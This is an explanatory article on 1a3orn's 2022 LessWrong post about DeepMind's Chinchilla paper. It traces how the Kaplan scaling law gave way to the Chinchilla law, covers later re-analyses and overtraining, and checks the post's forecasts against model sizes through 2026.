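# "New Scaling Laws for Large Language Models": 1a3orn's 2022 explainer on the Chinchilla paper

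## 2020 to March 2022: the first scaling law and the race for larger models

"New Scaling Laws for Large Language Models" is a short post published on 1 April 2022 by 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in artificial intelligence. It explains a paper that the AI company DeepMind had released three days earlier. The paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), reported that developers were building their language models too large and training them on too little text. Another user had posted a bare link to the paper the day before 1a3orn's post, according to LessWrong's *Language Models* page, an index of posts on the subject.

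The paper overturned a rule that OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, had published in January 2020. The rule told developers how large a model should be, given a fixed amount of computing to train it.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and training compute

A language model estimates how likely a piece of text is. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by having it predict each next token. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make those predictions slightly better. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and the size of its training data, D, is the number of tokens it trains on.

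The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a test text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over every token in the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. The loss cannot reach zero, because most sentences could sensibly continue in more than one way.

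Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training takes. The OpenAI researchers, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for it. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

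C ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. This error hardly matters when the compute budgets being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

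Because N and D are multiplied together, a larger model has to train on less text when C is fixed. In 1a3orn's example, a model with 1 million parameters trained on ten books takes about as much compute as a model with 10 million parameters trained on one. The compute used for GPT-3 could instead have trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one with 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion tokens.

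With a fixed amount of compute, a very small model runs out of capacity and stops improving however much text it is trained on, while a very large one uses up the compute before it has been trained on enough text. The compute-optimal split between model size and training text is somewhere in between, where the loss is lowest for that amount of compute. A developer can't find it by trial and error at full scale, since a single run might cost 10 million dollars (1a3orn's figure). It is more practical to train many small models, look for a pattern and extrapolate.

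### The Kaplan law

Kaplan and colleagues did this with transformers, the type of neural network used in almost all large language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points from other users. The researchers varied the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

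When data was plentiful, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. More data and more compute had similar effects. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent, provided it was split between model size and data in the best way at each level. These relationships are power laws, and some of them held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

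That regularity is what made a budgeting rule possible. For each level of compute they looked for the model size with the lowest loss, and found that the best size and the matching amount of data grow as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

This is the Kaplan law. The two exponents add up to one, as they must if C is proportional to N × D. With ten times the compute, the best model has 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times the parameters and trains on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues give these factors as 5.5 and 1.8. 1a3orn uses 5 and 2, a rounding that goes back to the OpenAI paper, and applies them twice to get a model 25 times as large, trained on 4 times the data, for a hundred times the compute. The post sums this up as "Model size is almost everything."

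The imbalance becomes extreme for large increases in compute. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, compute grows a billion-fold, and their law calls for a model more than a million times larger but only a few hundred times more text. Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, the portions of data that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, so the number of adjustments would grow less than tenfold. Adjustments have to happen one after another, but many machines can share the work on a large batch, which made this result attractive to companies that had many chips and wanted to train models quickly.

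Why should size deserve so much of the money? The answer lies in a formula that the researchers fitted to the progress of their training runs:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here L is the loss, S is the number of training steps (adjusted for batch size), and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The first term is the loss that remains because the model is too small, and the second is the loss that remains because training stopped too soon. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by about 41 percent, whereas doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5 percent. Because the second term soon becomes very small while the first falls slowly, a developer does best to stop training early and use the compute saved for a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues explicitly concluded that compute-efficient training stops well before the model has learned all it could.

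From the formula, they predicted that the best model size should grow as C^0.71, very close to the 0.73 they had found by direct comparison. The agreement suggests that the algebra is right, but it is weaker evidence for the law than it looks, because both numbers come from the same kind of training run and a flaw in the runs would affect both.

In the separate power laws for data and for parameters, the exponent for data is larger (0.095 against 0.076), so doubling the text helps more than doubling the model. This is consistent with the advice to favour size, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that restates the Kaplan law, notes an apparent contradiction. Because each doubling of data helps more, data needs fewer doublings to keep pace with model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 8 times larger needs only about 5 times as much text to avoid overfitting,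 where a model learns the quirks of its training text at the expense of general patterns.

That figure, however, is hard to reconcile with the budgeting rule. Under the Kaplan law, an eightfold larger model gets only about 2.2 times as much text. If the need for data grows faster than the amount the law allots, the allotment must fall short at some size, and the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their equations conflicted at sizes far beyond the models they had tested. After OpenAI published a follow-up paper, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist discussed the problem in *The scaling inconsistency*. The post argued that dataset size would soon replace model size as the limit on performance. Readers of the OpenAI papers therefore had some warning that the gains from adding parameters alone would end. But the warning applied to larger, future models and gave no reason to think that existing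 ones had the wrong balance of parameters and data.

### Larger models on the same amount of text

The same company released GPT-3 a few months after the scaling paper, and the two projects shared researchers. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits the Kaplan exponents with leading to models like GPT-3. Other developers followed with models of similar or greater size. Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest as of March 2022, all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

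| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
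| MT-NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the parameters nearly quadruple. The tokens stay at about 300 billion, except for LaMDA's, and the largest model trained on fewer than GPT-3 did. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, had already passed a trillion parameters, but their size isn't comparable.)

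Two weeks after the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in a blog post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), that the field had concentrated on adding parameters and that DeepMind had done the same with Gopher.

Models grew more slowly than the headlines suggested. *Is the scaling race finally on*, another LessWrong post from spring 2022, complains that companies had replicated GPT-3 "again and again" without going far beyond its size. According to that post, DeepMind already had Gopher in December 2020 but did not announce it for a year. MT-NLG, the largest of the five, was announced in October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* index. The largest dense model had grown threefold in the year and a half since GPT-3. The law would have supported a fivefold increase for every tenfold rise in compute, but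 nobody had yet spent ten times GPT-3's compute on a published dense model.

1a3orn claims only that the Kaplan law guided these companies "at least implicitly". The law called for more data as compute grew. MT-NLG used about 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3, and scaling up GPT-3 by that factor with the Kaplan exponents gives roughly 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. NVIDIA and Microsoft instead used 530 billion parameters and fewer tokens than GPT-3.

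But GPT-3 may be the wrong starting point. The OpenAI paper also contains a formula for the best model size, which gives between 300 and 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget, depending on the correction for batch size. By that standard GPT-3 was too small, and a developer who added parameters without adding data was moving towards the optimum. The formula is not very reliable at this scale, since GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model used to derive it. Still, it would have given an engineer in 2021 no reason to worry that 530 billion parameters were too many.

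Imitation probably also explains part of the pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the recurring figure of 300 billion tokens both to the Kaplan law and to the training setup of GPT-3, which later developers copied. The law could have contributed without producing that number, if it led people to think that the number deserved little attention and that the difficult and interesting work lay in spreading ever larger models over thousands of chips.

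The same assumption shaped plans for the next generation of models. 1a3orn points to NVIDIA, which had talked of training a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens, less than half a token per parameter. That run would take about 8.6 times GPT-3's compute. Scaling GPT-3 up to that much compute by the Kaplan exponents gives 840 billion parameters and 540 billion tokens, which is close to NVIDIA's projection.

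## April 2022: the Chinchilla experiment, and why the first law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a compute budget. The models had from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers analysed the runs in three ways. 1a3orn explains only one, the isoFLOP method, because it is the easiest to understand.

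### The isoFLOP method

"IsoFLOP" means equal FLOPs. The researchers chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. They trained the larger models on less text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute.

For each budget, they plotted final loss against model size. Every curve was U-shaped, with models that were too small on the left, models that were too large on the right, and the compute-optimal size at the bottom. The bottom usually fell between two of the sizes they had trained, so they fitted a parabola to each curve (with size on a logarithmic scale) and took its lowest point.

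Nine budgets give nine best sizes. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, these fall close to a straight line, and the slope of the line is the exponent:

N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51.

Under the Chinchilla law, the best model for ten times the compute has about 3.1 times the parameters and trains on about 3.2 times the tokens. Under the Kaplan law, the factors were 5.4 and 1.9. When the researchers repeated the fit on random subsets of their data, the exponent for parameter count mostly stayed between 0.46 and 0.53, well below Kaplan's 0.73.

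Since parameters and tokens grow at almost the same rate, the number of tokens per parameter hardly changes. It is 20 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 22 for one with 10 billion. The five large models of early 2022 had between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Extending the line to Gopher's compute budget gives a model with 63 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because Gopher used almost 200 times as much compute as the largest runs in the isoFLOP experiment.

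### The other two approaches and the loss formula

Another approach used the loss throughout each training run, whereas the isoFLOP method uses only the final loss. The researchers trained each model size for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50 for both exponents and a best size of 67 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

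The last approach, the parametric fit, describes all the runs with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The budgeting rule follows from the formula with a little calculus. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N). Substituting this and looking for the lowest loss gives the condition

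αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, the split is right when one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, and estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was only 40 billion parameters. Other researchers later traced the gap between this approach's results and those of the other two approaches to a faulty fit.

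They repeated the isoFLOP analysis on two other datasets. The exponent for N was 0.50 on C4, a set of web pages, and 0.53 on GitHub code, so the result did not depend on one dataset.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The fitted formula predicts that Chinchilla should have a lower loss, because Gopher was limited far more by its amount of training text than by its size. For Gopher, the formula's data term is about five times the size term. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size adds about 0.03 to the predicted loss, and the extra text subtracts about 0.09.

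Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Professional forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4 percent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, but both models scored under 45 percent on all four, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language and reasoning problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

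The comparison is not a perfectly clean one, since DeepMind had changed more than the split between parameters and tokens:

- Chinchilla used a newer optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters (AdamW in place of Adam), and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training.
- Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, differed slightly from Gopher's. About 94 percent of the tokens were the same.
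- Its training mix had somewhat more books and somewhat fewer web pages.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model once with Gopher's optimiser settings and once with Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla's gave a clearly lower loss. So some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher probably comes from its optimiser settings. How much is unknown, because DeepMind did not retrain Gopher with them.

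A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's analysis. The researchers trained a model of roughly each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one reached a lower final loss.

They also warned about test leakage. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the test sets, which could inflate its scores for predicting text. They therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a concern.

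Even with these reservations, the result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. It is much weaker evidence about the optimal size, because comparing only two large runs doesn't show whether a model with 40 or 100 billion parameters would have done better than Chinchilla.

### The learning-rate explanation

1a3orn called it "pretty definite" that OpenAI had got the scaling law wrong, and gave an explanation from the DeepMind paper that concerns the learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero over the first steps (warmup), then lower it gradually until the end of the run (decay). The model learns quickly from the large early steps, and the small late steps refine the result without overwriting what the model has already learned.

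The learning rate's decay has to be planned around the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run noticeably raises the final loss. OpenAI had used one schedule for all its models and measured the loss at points partway through training. A model that has seen 10 billion tokens on a schedule meant for 130 billion is still taking large steps, so its loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which distorted the law, according to both the paper and the post.

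The Chinchilla paper gave a second reason, which 1a3orn left out. Many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and DeepMind saw a slight bend in its results as models grew, so a line fitted to very small models would give wrong predictions for larger ones.

The argument about decay had a gap, though. A badly planned schedule raises the loss, but it changes the exponent only if it moves the best model size by different amounts at different budgets. DeepMind had not tested whether this happens.

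### What Porian and colleagues found

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues did test it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected the suspected faults one after another, measuring the exponent again each time. They did over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

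| Setup (each row adds a correction) | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

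The starting values are higher than the Kaplan law's 0.73, but OpenAI originally measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after a mathematical correction for batch size.

The largest drop came from counting the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of both the model's size and its compute. That makes little difference in a large model, but in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the last layer accounts for more than 90 percent of the parameters that do the computing. Leaving it out makes the small models look much smaller than they are, so the growth from small to large looks steeper.

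Warmup similarly distorted the results. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For the smallest compute budgets, the best amount of training text was close to or below that figure, so small models seemed to need a lot of text because they had to keep training just to finish warmup. Larger models were already past warmup, so they seemed to need only a little more text, and the rest of the compute appeared to be better used for adding parameters. An effect that differs this way between small and large models can change the exponent in a scaling law.

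Matching the decay to each run, the correction that the DeepMind paper and 1a3orn had pointed to, lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. In the last row of the table, the researchers kept the learning rate constant and tuned the rate, the batch size and one further optimiser setting for each model size. The exponent came out at 0.497. OpenAI's fixed batches of about 500,000 tokens had been far too large for small models, some of which would have reached their best stopping point after only a few hundred steps.

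Decay mattered so little because the best run at these budgets never exceeded 10 billion tokens. On a schedule planned for 131 billion tokens, the learning rate falls by less than 1.5 percent over the first 10 billion. All the runs OpenAI was comparing therefore had practically the same, constant learning rate after warmup, so the schedule didn't distort the law by penalizing some runs more than others.

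An appendix by Porian and colleagues cites 1a3orn's post as an example of the decay explanation. In fairness to the post, they knew of no other explanation in the literature before their own work, and they found that decay does lower the loss substantially, especially at larger budgets. The phrase "learning rate schedule" in the DeepMind paper could also cover warmup, which did turn out to matter. But the paper's supporting experiment varied only the decay, and 1a3orn also wrote about how the rate falls during a run.

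Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their result towards DeepMind's ratio. They checked this against their tuning data and concluded that the effect was probably small. Their models are also much smaller than DeepMind's largest, although they are about the right size for explaining OpenAI's error. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently reached part of the same diagnosis. They attributed the error to OpenAI's way of counting parameters, combined with the small size of its models, but did not identify the warmup problem.

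### Checks of the Chinchilla law in 2025 and 2026

Later work has supported the equal growth of parameters and tokens more firmly than the figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper did not match the model designs listed beside them. All 50 counts differed from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Refitting the loss formula with the corrected counts changed little. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 and varied even less with compute than before.

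They then deliberately introduced larger errors. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because that number is a much larger share of a small model's parameters. OpenAI's omission of the last layer was roughly this second type of error, which helps explain why it did so much harm while DeepMind's discrepancies, which looked larger, did almost none.

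*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a weakness in the isoFLOP method. The method fits a parabola to each loss curve, but the curves are not true parabolas. When α and β differ, one side is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the real minimum, even with noise-free data. The estimate is off by the same factor at every compute budget, so the exponents are still correct and only the recommended model sizes and amounts of data are wrong. With DeepMind's published values and a realistic range of model sizes, the error is a few percent at most.

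Errors are more serious when the tested sizes aren't centred on the minimum. If the sizes are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the exponents are again unaffected, but if the offset grows with compute, the exponents change too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the published curves of DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Meta had used the isoFLOP method to plan the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Czech and colleagues recovered the data points from Meta's published chart and compared the method with a parametric fit. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the isoFLOP method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. This wasted 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million (range $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After they removed off-centre and nearly flat curves, the two methods agreed almost exactly.

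A 60 percent error wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute, which suggests that the valley has a wide, flat floor, so a developer can miss the bottom by a fair distance without losing much. The same comparison on data from DeepMind's own experiment gave a larger waste, 37.9 percent of the compute budget before the data was cleaned and 12.5 percent after. Neither figure is an estimate of the waste for Chinchilla itself, because DeepMind considered all three approaches when it chose the model's size.

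These costs are only as reliable as the formula behind them, and the formula has problems of its own. Because it simply adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, checked this on two large sets of training runs and found that it is false. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added up. They proposed a small change:

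L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is DeepMind's formula. Letting k vary typically cut the prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3, mostly for models with far too much or far too little text for their size. The old formula was already accurate when text and model size were close to balanced. Extrapolating from it is risky, because at the largest budgets the two formulas give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by up to a factor of 100, and the new one follows the measured trend more closely. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends replacing the formula altogether with a neural network trained to predict the loss.

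The exponent has held up better, although it isn't settled to the second decimal. Czech and colleagues got about 0.57 for N when they fitted the formula to 217 of DeepMind's smaller runs. But *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.5, both in DeepMind's data and in Farseer, one of the two sets of runs that Videau and colleagues used. In that analysis, the best number of tokens per parameter depends on two fitted coefficients, so a developer with different data or a different model design would have to measure it again rather than assume it is 20.

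## The forecast that models would stop growing, and what happened by 2026

1a3orn ends the post with a few consequences of the new law, the boldest being that "we shouldn't see larger language models... at all ..." 1a3orn based this forecast on a table in which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how much compute and text a model of a given size needs to be compute-optimal.

| Parameters | Training compute (Gopher = 1) | Training tokens |
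|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion |
| 280 billion | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion |
| 520 billion | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 221.3 | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 22,516 | 216.2 trillion |

If the best size grows as the square root of compute, then the compute needed grows as the square of the size. A model with 520 billion parameters is 7.8 times as large as the one in the first row, so it would need about 60 (7.8²) times as much compute. A model with a trillion parameters would need a little over 220 times as much.

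MT-NLG, the largest dense model at the time, had 530 billion parameters but was trained with less than twice Gopher's compute. A developer who accepted the new law therefore had no reason to build anything larger until compute had grown about 60-fold. 1a3orn imagined a hundredfold increase, with new chips making compute ten times cheaper and Google spending ten times as much. Even that would justify only about 670 billion parameters, a quarter more than MT-NLG had.

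The post adds that the wait might be longer, because DeepMind's results pointed to slightly smaller models at large budgets than the trend implied. By the parametric fit, the trillion-parameter model would need about 1,100 times Gopher's compute, but that fit was faulty, so 220 times is the better figure.

One commenter pointed out that compute was growing exponentially, and AI developers' use of it even faster than Moore's law, and saw no reason for models to stop growing. Another asked why a developer couldn't just train a large model for longer. Longer training alone would be impractical, since a two-month run would become a ten-year one. The first objection is stronger. A 60-fold increase in compute is about six doublings, which take twelve years at one doubling every two years but only three years at one every six months. The post gave no growth rate, so its "few years" was little more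 than a guess.

### Dense models from 2022 to 2024

Taken literally, the post was wrong about existing models as well as future ones. It said that the largest language models anyone was likely to see for a while already existed, and it meant models of about half a trillion parameters. But the DeepMind paper mentions two mixture-of-experts models above a trillion, Switch Transformer with 1.7 trillion and GLaM with 1.2 trillion.

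The table doesn't apply to such models. In them, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training compute then depends on the active parameters, the ones each token uses, so a developer can add experts without using much more compute per token.

There was some reason to ignore these models in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues cited work suggesting that the advantage of adding experts shrinks as models get larger. But they warned that this work had used a fixed number of training tokens, as OpenAI's had, and might have underestimated the advantage.

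A dense counterexample came three days after the post, on 4 April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. It had 540 billion parameters, 2 percent more than MT-NLG, and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training used about 4.4 times as much compute as Gopher's. For that much compute, the table's rule would give roughly 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

PaLM contradicts the forecast as worded, but it is weak evidence against the reasoning. Google announced it six days after the DeepMind paper came out, so Google must have chosen its size, and almost certainly finished training it, before outsiders could read about the new law. The choices developers made once they knew the law and had the compute to build bigger models matter more.

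Meta reached that point in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 66 times Gopher's compute. Compute had therefore grown by the amount the table listed for a 520-billion-parameter model within 27 months of the post, and the commenter who expected it to grow quickly was right.

But the model was no larger than its predecessors. For that budget, the table's rule gives about 550 billion parameters and 11.6 trillion tokens. Meta used a quarter fewer parameters and a third more tokens. It based this choice on its own isoFLOP experiments, which, according to a later re-analysis by Czech and colleagues, had overestimated the best number of tokens. With about 15 times PaLM's compute, Meta trained a dense model three quarters of PaLM's size. Under the Kaplan law, the best model for that increase in compute would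 have been about seven times as large as PaLM.

### Model sizes in 2026

By 2026 the largest models with published sizes were mixture-of-experts models with several times as many parameters as any model in the post. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, release their models' weights, and *Kimi K2* (Moonshot, 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describe the training. The last column below is calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

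| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (Gopher = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 66 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 17 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model when it came out, according to The Decoder, but Moonshot soon released a larger one. *Kimi K3* (2026), released in July, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage of predicting text, so Moonshot did not make the model larger to get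 from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

V4-Pro uses only 3 percent of its parameters for each token, so training it took about 17 times as much compute as training Gopher. A dense model with the same 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken about 550 times as much. Kimi K3 has ten times as many parameters as Gopher but uses little more than a third as much compute per token.

The sizes of the leading closed models are much less certain, since their developers don't publish parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from how many obscure facts the models know. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened by reasoning, as it could the answer to a logic puzzle, so it has to store that fact in its parameters, and each parameter holds roughly 2 to 4 bits. Li asked about 1,400 factual questions of 93 open-weight models with known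 sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so a closed model's score can be converted into an approximate size.

By these estimates, several closed models were plausibly larger than the largest open model of the time, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The margin of error is about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of 2 trillion is compatible with anything from 700 billion to 6 trillion. Estimates above 1.6 trillion also extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the line. Models that refuse many questions score lower than their knowledge would justify, so the method underestimates their size.

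Li's results suggest one reason why total size kept growing. Other researchers had found that newer models do as well on standard benchmarks as much larger old ones. But newer models answered no more of Li's questions about obscure facts correctly than older models of the same size. Among mixture-of-experts models, scores also followed the total parameter count more closely than the active one. Developers who want a model to recall more facts therefore still have a reason to add parameters, and they can do so with little extra computation by adding experts.

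The post's wording was wrong because it took "language model" to mean "dense language model". With "dense" added, the forecast does well. PaLM exceeded the old record by only 10 billion parameters, and Meta stayed below it with 15 times the compute. It is harder to say whether the dense version held for closed models, because their scores on Li's questions don't show whether they are dense. A company could have a dense model of a trillion parameters or more without anyone outside knowing.

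### Running costs and overtraining

1a3orn also expected models to become cheaper to run, with services such as OpenAI's GPT-3 costing at most a third as much to provide at the same quality. However, 1a3orn acknowledged not knowing how providers split their spending between running models and training them.

Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the compute needed is roughly proportional to the model's size. By the table's rule, GPT-3's training compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters, which is 3.5 times smaller than GPT-3 and should also be better. By DeepMind's loss formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 32 billion parameters to match GPT-3. That is a 5.5-fold saving, so the estimate of "at least 3x" was cautious.

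It was too cautious in another way, because developers had a reason to keep shrinking models past the Chinchilla optimum. The Chinchilla law leaves out the cost of running a model after training. Training a still smaller model on still more text, known as overtraining, costs extra once but saves money on every token the model processes for its users. With enough users, the saving exceeds the extra cost.

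Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. They fixed the loss that the developer wants to reach and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × I, with L(N, D) fixed.

Here I is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both users' input and its own output. The first term is the compute for training, and the second is the compute for running the model. They used DeepMind's formula for the loss.

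In one of their examples, a developer plans a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Running the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10²² fewer FLOPs, but the extra training takes about 0.7 × 10²² more, so the net saving is 17 percent of total compute. For a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent. If users run few tokens compared with the amount of training text, the Chinchilla law is still about right.

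The best N and D have to be found numerically, but a little calculus gives the condition that they satisfy:

αA/N^α = (1 + I/(3D)) × βB/D^β

With I = 0, this is the condition behind the Chinchilla law. The more use a developer expects, the larger the bracket, and the further the balance shifts towards a smaller model trained on more text.

Developers have gone far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, over 90 times that ratio. Its training compute was only about 1.25 times Gopher's. Under the table's rule, that compute would have gone to a model of about 75 billion parameters. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.93 for the larger model and 1.95 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. Meta accepted a predicted loss about 0.02 higher in exchange for a model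 that takes about a ninth as much compute to run.

Putting Llama 3 8B's size and amount of training text into the condition above gives I ≈ 70 trillion tokens. Meta's choice therefore took the least total compute, for training and use, to reach that loss if people were going to run about 70 trillion tokens through the model, nearly five times as many as it trained on. That isn't an absurd amount for a free model that anyone can download.

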